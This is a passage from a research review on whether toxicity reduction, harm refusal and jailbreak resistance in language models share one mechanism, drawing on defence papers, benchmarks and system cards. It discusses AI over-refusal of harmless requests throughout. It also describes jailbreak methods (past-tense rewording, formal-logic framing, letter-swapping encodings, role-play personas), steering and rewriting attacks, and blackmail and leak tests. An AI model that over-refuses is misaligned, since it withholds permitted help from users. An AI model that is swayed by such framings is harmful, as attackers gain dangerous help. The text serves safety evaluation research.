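| Automated search | ASGuard | 1 | 96.7 | 59.5 |
| Formal logic | None | 30 | 88.5 | 28.9 |
| Formal logic | Fine-tuning | 0 | 59.3 | 1.6 |
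| Formal logic | Representation bending | 13 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Formal logic | ASGuard | 13 | 97.1 | 64.9 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated both attacks, but the model also refused far fewer plainly worded harmful prompts. Jailbreak resistance improved and harm refusal got worse, which a single disposition behind both would not allow. (The harmful prompts come from a set called OR-Bench Toxic, but the test counts refusals and doesn't measure toxic language.)

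Over-refusal almost disappeared at the same time. The model probably learned to refuse prompts that looked like the attack and to answer nearly everything else. The everyday chat in the training data may have contributed, since Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers weakens refusal.

ASGuard stopped the automated search slightly better than fine-tuning did, and it also increased refusals of plain harmful prompts. So resistance to that attack doesn't have to conflict with harm refusal, and the loss came from a crude method. Fine-tuning did better against the formal logic attack, stopping every attempt while ASGuard let 13% succeed. Representation bending did worst against this attack, because it made the model refuse a larger share of harmless prompts than harmful ones.

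### The price in over-refusal

ASGuard avoids the loss of harm refusal, but it makes the model less useful. The researchers developed the method on an attack that puts the request in the past tense. They first look for attention heads that contribute to the model's answer when the attack succeeds but not when it fails, and in Llama they found 11. They then learn scaling factors for the outputs of those heads that make the model more likely to refuse. Finally, they fine-tune the model on refusals with the scaling in place, and remove the scaling afterwards. They aim to teach the model a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads.

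The main test used 20 past-tense versions of each of 100 harmful requests. One of the competing defences was circuit breakers, a 2024 method that trains a model to divert the activations that lead to harmful output, so that it refuses or its answer becomes incoherent. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages, except for the R-Score, which Park and colleagues use to summarise side effects.

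| Defence | Attack success | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | R-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 88.5 | 28.9 | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21 | 94.1 | 50.8 | 72.4 |
| ASGuard | 8 | 96.4 | 66.8 | 71.8 |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3 | 91.9 | 80.3 | 52.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 30.6 |

The R-Score, short for robustness score, is the average of three terms:

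R = (100/3) · [ (T − T₀)/(100 − T₀) + 1 − (H − H₀)/(100 − H₀) + 1 − |M − M₀|/M₀ ]

T is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, H is the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and M is the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The subscript 0 marks the original model's values. The three terms for circuit breakers are −0.296, 0.214 and 1, which average to 30.6 on a scale of 100. The terms for ASGuard are 0.687, 0.467 and 1, which average to 71.8.

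An unmodified model scores 66.7, because its first term is 0 and the other two are 1. (Park and colleagues leave that cell blank, and the figure in the table is calculated from their formula.) ASGuard is therefore only five points better than the unmodified model on this score, which leaves out attack success. Circuit breakers lost about 26 points through over-refusal and another 10 because refusals of harmful prompts fell by 3.4 percentage points. That small drop counts heavily because the original model had only 11.5 percentage points left to gain.

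In every row of the table, lower attack success comes with higher over-refusal. This looks like a real conflict, but it is between jailbreak resistance and usefulness, which is not one of the three targets. The harmless prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the over-refusal rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday requests.

The increase in over-refusal depends partly on the method. Representation bending cut the past-tense attack's success rate to 11% but raised over-refusal to 77.9%, both worse than ASGuard's results. When Park and colleagues applied ASGuard's procedure to ten randomly chosen heads, attack success fell to 5% but over-refusal rose to 89.0%, so targeting the right heads seems to preserve some usefulness. HARC's training lowered both attack success and over-refusal in two smaller models, which shows that reducing one doesn't always increase the other.

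The result for circuit breakers may also reflect one configuration more than the method itself. Park and colleagues retrained circuit breakers with their own data and settings. In the other three models they tested, the method lowered attack success by only 2 to 8 points and hardly changed over-refusal. ASGuard, by contrast, raised over-refusal in all four models, most sharply in Qwen 2.5 7B, where it rose from 12.9% to 70.5%.

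### Judging the answer instead of the request

These defences all teach a model to refuse. OpenAI has since tried to reduce harm while relying less on refusal, using a method called safe completion. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training makes models depend too much on the apparent intent of a request. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks material but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

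Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s

where h measures how helpful the answer is and s how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed harmful answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0. It earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal that also offers safe alternatives, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, earns 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to help as far as it safely can, even when it must withhold what the user asked for.

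The team compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. In the table, "more helpful" is the percentage of comparisons that each model won, excluding ties.

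| Model | Safety training | Answers judged safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training made answers much more helpful without making them less safe. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair of models and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. The controlled pair is better evidence because o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differ in many ways besides this training.

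Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar results. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use requests, whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and stayed about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but a model trained to offer alternatives was almost bound to score higher, because the grading scheme gave one point for a bare refusal and three for concrete alternatives.

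The safe-completion version was slightly less safe only on malicious requests about illicit activity, possibly because fuller answers have more chances to reveal something harmful. Yuan and colleagues expect these extra failures to be mild, because unsafe answers in general became less serious. In a separate test on dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

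Much of the apparent conflict between safety and usefulness therefore came from making models either answer in full or refuse outright. A test that counts only outright refusals would score a safe-completion model as worse at harm refusal even if the model gave attackers no more help. But the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than a jailbreak test, so we can't conclude from these results whether safe completion improves jailbreak resistance.

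A developer can use safe completion without giving up refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the model's refusal boundary while making the response more constructive.

### Toxicity filters and minority dialects

Toxicity reduction has had a different harmful side effect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium. One was further training on non-toxic text, and the other three steered or filtered the model's output. They tested the models on harmless tweets in African-American English, their equivalents in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and harmless tweets that mention minority groups.

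The main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 is like guessing among 20 equally likely words. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Perplexity on African-American English started out about three times as high as on White-Aligned English, and the strongest setting of another method raised it to almost 400 times as high. That last figure is a poor guide to practical use, because strong versions of this method made the model predict text extremely badly in general.

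Human judgements support the milder results. Crowdworkers usually rated the detoxified models' continuations as worse than ordinary GPT-2's for prompts in either dialect. The decline was larger for prompts in African-American English, after which the detoxified models often changed the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mislabel it as toxic, and many toxic comments mention minority groups in order to attack them. A method that learns from these labels therefore steers the model away from the dialect and from mentioning the groups, as well as from abuse.

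*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a similar effect from filtering toxic documents out of the training data. An unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtered models did worse on text about women. Among ethnic groups, filtering reduced performance most on text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text best.

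This harm is serious, but it is a loss of usefulness for particular groups and doesn't show a conflict with refusal or jailbreak resistance. It also comes largely from a crude method, since a model doesn't have to write a dialect badly to avoid insults. The same fault could still affect newer methods. For example, Lee, Bai and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on labelled online comments, so errors in those labels could carry over to the DPO training pairs they made with it.

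### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that better alignment methods could make models easier to misalign. They reason that a model can only learn good behaviour by learning what distinguishes it from bad behaviour. The more cleanly the model separates the two, the easier it may be for an attacker to reverse its behaviour without changing anything else. They describe three ways an attacker could do this.

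Better alignment can make a model easier to attack through steering. If a single direction in the model's internal states separates good from bad behaviour on every prompt, an attacker with access to those states can add that direction to make the model give the bad answer. In a less aligned model, the internal states for good and bad behaviour overlap more, so steering works less reliably.

An attacker who can only write prompts could jailbreak a model, for example by getting it to play a bad character. According to earlier work cited by West and Aydin, a long enough prompt can amplify any remaining misalignment. They add that removing more of the misalignment also makes the model better at distinguishing good from bad, which would make the jailbreak more effective.

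In the third route, the attacker leaves the aligned model unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite the aligned model's answers so that they express opposing values. A better-aligned model could make this easier because it is more useful for producing the second model's training examples.

The article is an opinion piece without experiments, and the cases above give it mixed support. InstructGPT fits the pattern best, since the same training made it more responsive to requests for both civil and offensive text. But OpenAI had trained it mainly to follow instructions, and had not trained it to hold to good values when a user asked for something else. The result shows only that a more controllable model is easier to misuse, which is narrower than the article's claim. The GPT-4 results in *DecodingTrust* can be read the same way.

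The ASGuard results don't support the paradox. After training, the model refused many more harmless prompts, whereas a sharper sense of harm should have made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. HARC is a more direct test, because it trains a model's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly. Average attack success fell by more than three quarters in the two smaller models, but it should have risen if the paradox held.

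Earlier results on attacks that change the model itself also generally suggest that better-aligned models are harder to subvert. When OpenAI's researchers rewarded o3-mini for giving bad advice, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, Llama 2 70B still gave harmful answers less often than Qwen 72B, though the gap was much smaller without the default system prompts. Smaller versions of Llama 2 had also refused plain harmful requests more reliably than Qwen's, but the two models differ in far more than their alignment.

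Li, Chen and colleagues found that toxic pretraining data gave a model a slightly clearer internal representation of toxicity, and that steering away from toxicity then worked better. If West and Aydin's steering argument is right, steering the same model towards toxicity should also work better than it does in a model pretrained on clean data. This remains an open question, which could be tested by reversing the sign of the steering vector in both models.

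The attack that rewrites answers is harder to prevent because training the first model can't control what happens to its text afterwards. But an attacker could also rewrite a poorly aligned model's answers, and would gain most from whichever model writes the best answers. The danger therefore comes at least as much from the model's ability as from its alignment.

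## Do the scores rise and fall together across models?

Researchers can also test the three views without changing any model, by comparing scores across many models. If one disposition were behind all three targets, a model that did well on one would usually do well on the others, and a single latent factor would explain most of the differences between models. If the targets were separate, explaining those differences would take several factors.

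### From single answers to latent factors

Item response theory comes from human testing. It treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question, and it estimates the models' abilities and the prompts' difficulty together from the pattern of safe and unsafe answers. In the two-parameter version, the chance that model m answers prompt j safely is

P(safe) = σ( aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ) )

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's ability is θ. The prompt's difficulty b is the ability at which a safe answer becomes as likely as an unsafe one, and its discrimination a sets how sharply the chance changes around that point.

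Suppose two prompts each have a difficulty of 1. If the first has a discrimination of 2, a model with ability 0 answers it safely 12% of the time and a model with ability 2 does so 88% of the time. If the second has a discrimination of 0.5, the same models answer it safely 38% and 62% of the time. The first prompt therefore distinguishes the two models much better.

This weighting can distinguish models with similar raw scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models answered more than 95% of the prompts safely, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates presumably depend on a few prompts.

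In item response theory, θ is usually called "ability", but a safe answer is often just a refusal, so θ is closer to a tendency. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a system prompt to tell models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When every request included this system prompt, the models' estimated θ on HarmBench typically rose by 1.69. A rise of that size would increase a model's refusal rate from 50% to 84% on a prompt with a discrimination of 1.

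Factor analysis then looks for latent factors behind the correlations between benchmarks. With one factor F, a model's standardised ability on benchmark j is λⱼF plus a part specific to that benchmark, where λⱼ is the benchmark's loading. The predicted correlation between benchmarks i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and a benchmark with a loading of −0.7 should correlate with the first at −0.63. If the predicted correlations differ too much from the observed ones, the analyst adds another factor.

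### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 chat models, with 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, on eight benchmarks with 5,067 usable prompts in total. For the factor analysis, they kept the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and analysed the correlations between those abilities.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly. Its error measure was 0.32, and a close fit would be below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and three explained 77%. On a second fit measure, which should exceed 0.95, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was only 0.10, partly because some pairs were strongly negatively correlated.

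The table shows how the benchmarks grouped. The third column gives the study's own description of each benchmark.

| Factor | Benchmark | Tests | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model as judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Harm refusal | Language model as judge |
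| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text similarity |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harm refusal | Phrase matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Phrase matching |

Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer more harmless requests. These scores correlate negatively with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.77 and −0.67), which correlate with each other at 0.89. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The refusal-control version of the single-disposition view predicts this pattern, but the character version doesn't require it.

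The other two factors are harder to interpret. Refusal strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 but with truthfulness at only 0.01. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet Do-Not-Answer groups with TruthfulQA and AdvBench falls under "contextual harm". The five harm-refusal benchmarks are thus spread over all three factors.

The factors also correspond to the scoring methods. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the first group, and phrase matching scored both in the third. These two methods can give very different results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching and 2.7% when scored by a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. A scoring error can create a factor only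 if it affects some models more than others. Some models refuse in unusual words, and phrase matching would undercount their refusals on every benchmark that uses it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern and say they can't cleanly decide between two and three factors. They also fitted a model to all the individual answers in one step, and one dimension was clearly too few. Two dimensions did best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and adding a third improved predictions for unseen models by less than half as much as adding the second had. The safe conclusion is that these benchmarks measure at least two things.

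None of the eight benchmarks measures toxic language, so the study can't show whether toxicity reduction moves with the other two targets.

### Plain and disguised requests

By the definitions used here, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) measures jailbreak resistance, although the study labels it a test of harm refusal. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) built the test by rewriting harmful requests from an existing test set in five literary or scholarly styles. The rewritten prompts keep the harmful aim but hide it behind a task such as interpretation or commentary.

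AHB's correlation with HarmBench is therefore evidence that harm refusal and jailbreak resistance rise and fall together across models. The definitions alone don't guarantee this, because AHB doesn't let an attacker fall back on the plain request when the disguise fails. The shared scoring method and the breadth of the sample may each account for part of the correlation. A sample this varied probably includes some models that refuse very little, and those will do badly on both benchmarks whatever the mechanism.

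The relationship looks much weaker among models that already refuse nearly all plain requests. Galisai and colleagues tested 31 recent models and got harmful answers to 3.84% of the plain requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. The rate on the rewritten requests ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the rates on plain requests are all close to zero, they can explain little of this variation.

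These results are compatible because a benchmark of plain harmful requests can separate models that usually refuse from those that often comply, but still be nearly useless for ranking the first group on jailbreak resistance.

### What a refusal can hide

A model can also refuse a plain request while giving harmful replies a substantial probability. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, try to measure this with bounded continuation analysis. For a prompt x, the quantity they want is the total probability of all harmful continuations of L tokens:

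H = Σ p(y | x), summed over every continuation y that a judge labels harmful

Suppose a model starts with a refusing word with probability 0.7 and a compliant one with probability 0.3, and that 90% of the compliant openings and none of the refusing ones lead to harmful text. Then H is 0.27. A test that always takes the most likely word would produce a refusal every time and give an attack success rate of zero.

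A model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so there are too many possible continuations to add up all their probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues therefore keep only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when these cover 99% of the probability or when they have kept two. For continuations of eight tokens, this leaves at most 256 to judge. Another language model labels each continuation, and the researchers add up the probabilities of those it labels harmful.

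The researchers applied this to four open models using JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests. They then put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates, including fictional frames and personas, and took the highest value that any template produced. All four models refused every plain request with decoding that always chose the most likely token.

| Model | Harmful probability, plain request | Harmful probability, worst of 18 templates | Requests with any harmful reply under the templates |
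|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

On plain requests, Mistral's harmful probability was about 50 times as high as Qwen 2.5 7B's. Under the templates, Qwen's was higher, at 0.907 compared with 0.782 for Mistral. Qwen therefore refuses plain requests very reliably but does so far less reliably when the wording changes, which the linked-stages view allows.

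The reversal is only partial, because Llama had the lowest harmful probability in both conditions. It shows that scores on the targets can diverge, but with only four models, two of them from the same family, it gives little evidence of how often they do.

A low value could also mean that the harmful continuations lie outside the search. If the two most likely tokens cover 95% of the probability at each of eight steps, the retained continuations cover 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of the total probability. The rest is never searched and isn't counted as harmful. Eight tokens are enough to show how a reply begins but rarely enough to show whether it would help anyone do harm.

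To test whether the measure predicts real answers, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 replies for each of 540 combinations of request and template and had a separate classifier judge them. Combinations with a higher estimated probability produced harmful replies more often. The rank correlation ranged from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for the highest-scoring model. The estimates are useful for ranking prompts within a model, but a difference as small as the one between 0.907 and 0.782 may not mean much.

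### Agent-safety scores

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over several steps. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another. They ran four of them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe.
- AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps.
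- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads.

Eighteen models had scores on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, and their rankings differed greatly across the three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Part of the problem is that a model can score well without good judgement. R-Judge's headline score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. With π at 0.527, it scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

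The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Wang and colleagues compared their data with random data of the same size, and no factor stood out from chance, so they did not conclude that agent safety has a common factor. But 18 models are too few to settle the question. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found that four benchmarks also did not agree on how to rank 12 models. They scored 0.10 on a measure of agreement where 1 would mean identical rankings.

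The audit also shows that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, R-Judge's score for recognising harmless records and AgentHarm's safety score correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

One strong correlation was between AgentHarm scores and resistance to three jailbreak templates in ordinary chat, at 0.72 after adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests. This again links declining harmful tasks with resisting jailbreaks, and this time differences in knowledge probably don't explain the link. But the estimate comes from only 19 models, and it ranged from 0.17 to 0.97 when the team resampled the developers. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so models that use tools poorly can score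 well without refusing.

### Evidence for a general factor

The best evidence for a single factor comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, many of them conversations in which the user keeps up the pressure. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories, including safety, honesty and robustness to attack. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54. One component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the next only 7.8%.

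The two studies counted refusals differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those from the eight benchmarks. Petrova and Burden's judge gave the top mark to replies that were both appropriate and helpful, so a model couldn't do well simply by refusing. OR-Bench-Hard, by contrast, brings out the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and much of the case against a single factor comes from that conflict. The judge may also have created part of the common factor. Claude Opus 4.5 marked every behaviour, so a bias towards a model's general manner could have raised all of that model's marks. The judge's scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 50 scenarios, but it and the human raters often disagreed about which faults a reply had.

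Specific weaknesses can also exist alongside a general factor. Robustness was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best overall, scored 4.88 out of 5 on safety and 4.03 on robustness. None of the six categories is devoted to toxic language, so this study doesn't fill that gap either.

### Why correlation cannot settle the mechanism

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor could come from developers applying similar training to many behaviours at once. A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Let E be the effort a developer puts into safety, and suppose that two entirely separate mechanisms both respond to it:

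toxicity reduction = 0.8E + 0.6u
jailbreak resistance = 0.8E + 0.6v

If E, u and v are independent and each has variance 1, the two scores correlate at 0.64. Factor analysis would find a common factor, but that factor would be the developer's effort, which isn't part of any model.

The audit suggests that developers matter this much. In a larger group of about 40 models, Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge scores and then compared developers that had at least three models each. The developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and about 57% in jailbreak resistance. These figures apply only to the developers in the sample, and we can't tell from them which of a developer's choices made the difference.

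Models from the same developer also often share training data and methods, so they aren't independent cases. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen family and another 52 are from Mistral, OpenAI and Google. Because these four companies supplied nearly half the sample, the effective number of independent observations is well below 192.

Capability is another possible common cause. In Petrova and Burden's study, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability, so capability could account for about half of its variance. But capability doesn't affect every safety score in the same way. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that small models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, refused plain harmful requests more reliably but were more likely to comply with some disguised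 ones. The paper attributes this to their better instruction-following. Capability could therefore hide a real connection between refusal and jailbreak resistance, just as developers' effort could create the appearance of one.

Comparing models from the same developer would remove some of these influences, especially if successive versions differed mainly in their training for one target. Researchers could also score the models' replies to harmless questions for toxic language and add the results to the analysis of 134 models. That would give a first estimate of whether toxicity varies with refusal strictness, but finding out why would require interventions on individual models.

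## What this means for how evaluations are divided

The evidence so far supports using several safety scores rather than one, because toxicity reduction seems to have its own mechanism and jailbreak resistance varies with the attack. Developers already divide their evaluations, but seldom into toxicity reduction, harm refusal and jailbreak resistance.

### What developers score separately

Companies that release large models usually publish a system card, which describes the model and how they tested it before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

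The chapter on harmlessness gives separate scores for harmful and harmless single-message requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. For harmful requests, Anthropic reports the percentage of replies that did not facilitate the harm, so refusals and safe alternatives both count as successes. For harmless requests, it reports the over-refusal rate, also as a percentage. The company tested most models twice, once through the programming interface (API) with no system prompt and once on its consumer site, claude.ai, with the site's system prompt.

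| Model | Harm withheld: API | Harm withheld: claude.ai | Over-refusal: API | Over-refusal: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worst of the four models on harmful requests and best on harmless ones. With claude.ai's system prompt, it matched the best on harmful requests. That prompt reduced harmful help and increased over-refusal in all four models, as one would expect if it made them more willing to refuse in general. The increase in over-refusal was small. For Fable 5.1, it was about a third of a percentage point, while harmful help fell from 5.33% of replies to 0.47%. The increase might be larger on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

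The card reports jailbreak resistance in separate chapters rather than as a single score. The harmlessness chapter uses conversations in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards harm. In the cybersecurity chapter, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model to reach a forbidden goal, and outside firms make their own attempts. One of them, Gray Swan, ran its automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and got useful information for only two, both dual-use.

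These results aren't comparable, because the cybersecurity tests include the classifiers that screen Fable's traffic and the harmlessness tests leave out such safeguards. A reader can't combine them to learn how well the model itself resists jailbreaks.

Anthropic has since released a successor, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new card seems to keep the same division, since the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the same chapter headings for cybersecurity, harmlessness and agentic safety.

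OpenAI separates jailbreaks from other safety evaluations more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safe completions in a chapter on model safety and jailbreaks in a chapter on robustness, with separate tests for fixed and multi-turn attacks. In an announcement about the model, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on safeguards, and Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also lists safety training and jailbreak robustness separately.

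Neither the harmlessness chapter of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card nor the model-safety and robustness chapters of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card have a section on toxic language. Perhaps current assistants are so rarely abusive without prompting that developers see little point in reporting it. But if toxicity has a partly separate mechanism, a model could become ruder in ordinary conversation while its refusal and jailbreak scores stayed the same or improved. Developers could check for this with little effort by scoring the toxicity of replies to a few thousand harmless questions.

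### Topic, failure and pressure

A category in a safety evaluation can describe the topic of the harm (such as weapons), the kind of failure (such as abusive wording), or the pressure on the model (such as role-play). When evaluators divide their results by only one of these, each category mixes results that differ in the other two.

Anthropic divides its scores for multi-turn conversations by topic. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The lower score for violent extremism could mean that the model had become worse at judging what to withhold on that subject, or easier to sway with certain framings on any subject.

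Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and found some evidence of the second problem, a weakness to framing. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The experts also saw it relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Opus 5. A developer would need different training to fix a weakness to framing than to fix a gap in one subject, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

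A model speaking as an extremist can produce both hateful language and harmful help in one reply, and a score for the topic combines the two. The hate category in StrongREJECT has the same problem.

OpenAI's chapter on safe completions has separate sections for challenging prompts, users under 18 and agent tasks. Age affects what a model should say, and agent tasks bring their own risks, but dividing by user and setting doesn't separate toxic wording from harmful help either.

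Evaluators could instead label every test item for topic, failure and pressure, then group the results to suit the question. The main drawback is that this requires many prompts. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages already make 112 combinations. With 100 prompts in each, a test would need 11,200 prompts for plain requests alone, or 44,800 if it also covered three kinds of attack.

Small groups also give uncertain results. If a model handles 84% of 1,200 prompts safely, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. In a group of 100 prompts, it is about 7 points, which is larger than most differences between successive models in the table above.

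Evaluators can use fewer prompts where a model nearly always responds the same way, because the margin of error for a given number of prompts is much smaller there. Measuring a success rate near 55% to a given margin of error takes about 50 times as many prompts as measuring one near 99.5%. Most current assistants refuse almost all plainly worded harmful requests, so evaluators could use far fewer of those and more disguised requests, where results vary much more.

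### Harmless versions of disguised requests

Developers now commonly report both refusal and over-refusal for plain requests, but they rarely report both for disguised ones. Anthropic gives no over-refusal rate for its multi-turn tests, and OpenAI's 91.5% doesn't measure how often Astra would refuse a harmless request presented the same way.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured how much this omission can hide. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and sent both sets to four open models. They then sent the same requests in a form that replaces letters with similar-looking characters. They call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests the harm gap:

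harm gap = r(harmful) − r(harmless)

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the gap between the two rates is 80 percentage points. If it refuses 90% of both, the gap is zero, because its refusals don't depend on whether the request is harmful.

| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
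| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 / 10 | 82 | 99 / 99 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 / 11 | 81 | 91 / 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 / 16 | 79 | 93 / 48 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 / 1 | 37 | 91 / 63 | 28 |

Llama refused harmless encoded requests as often as harmful ones, while Qwen still distinguished fairly well between the two. An ordinary jailbreak test would not show this difference, because it would include only the encoded harmful requests, on which the four models look much alike and Llama looks slightly the safest. Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% normally to 91% under attack, but most of that rise was matched by a rise in its refusals of harmless requests, so the 91% overstates how much safer it became.

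Testing harmless requests also revealed an improvement that didn't show up in the results for harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues followed one published training recipe through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. Over these stages, refusals of encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance and that, if anything, made the model seem less safe. But the harm gap on encoded requests, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, rose from 20 to 46 points. This implies that refusals of harmless encoded requests fell from about 79% to 48%.

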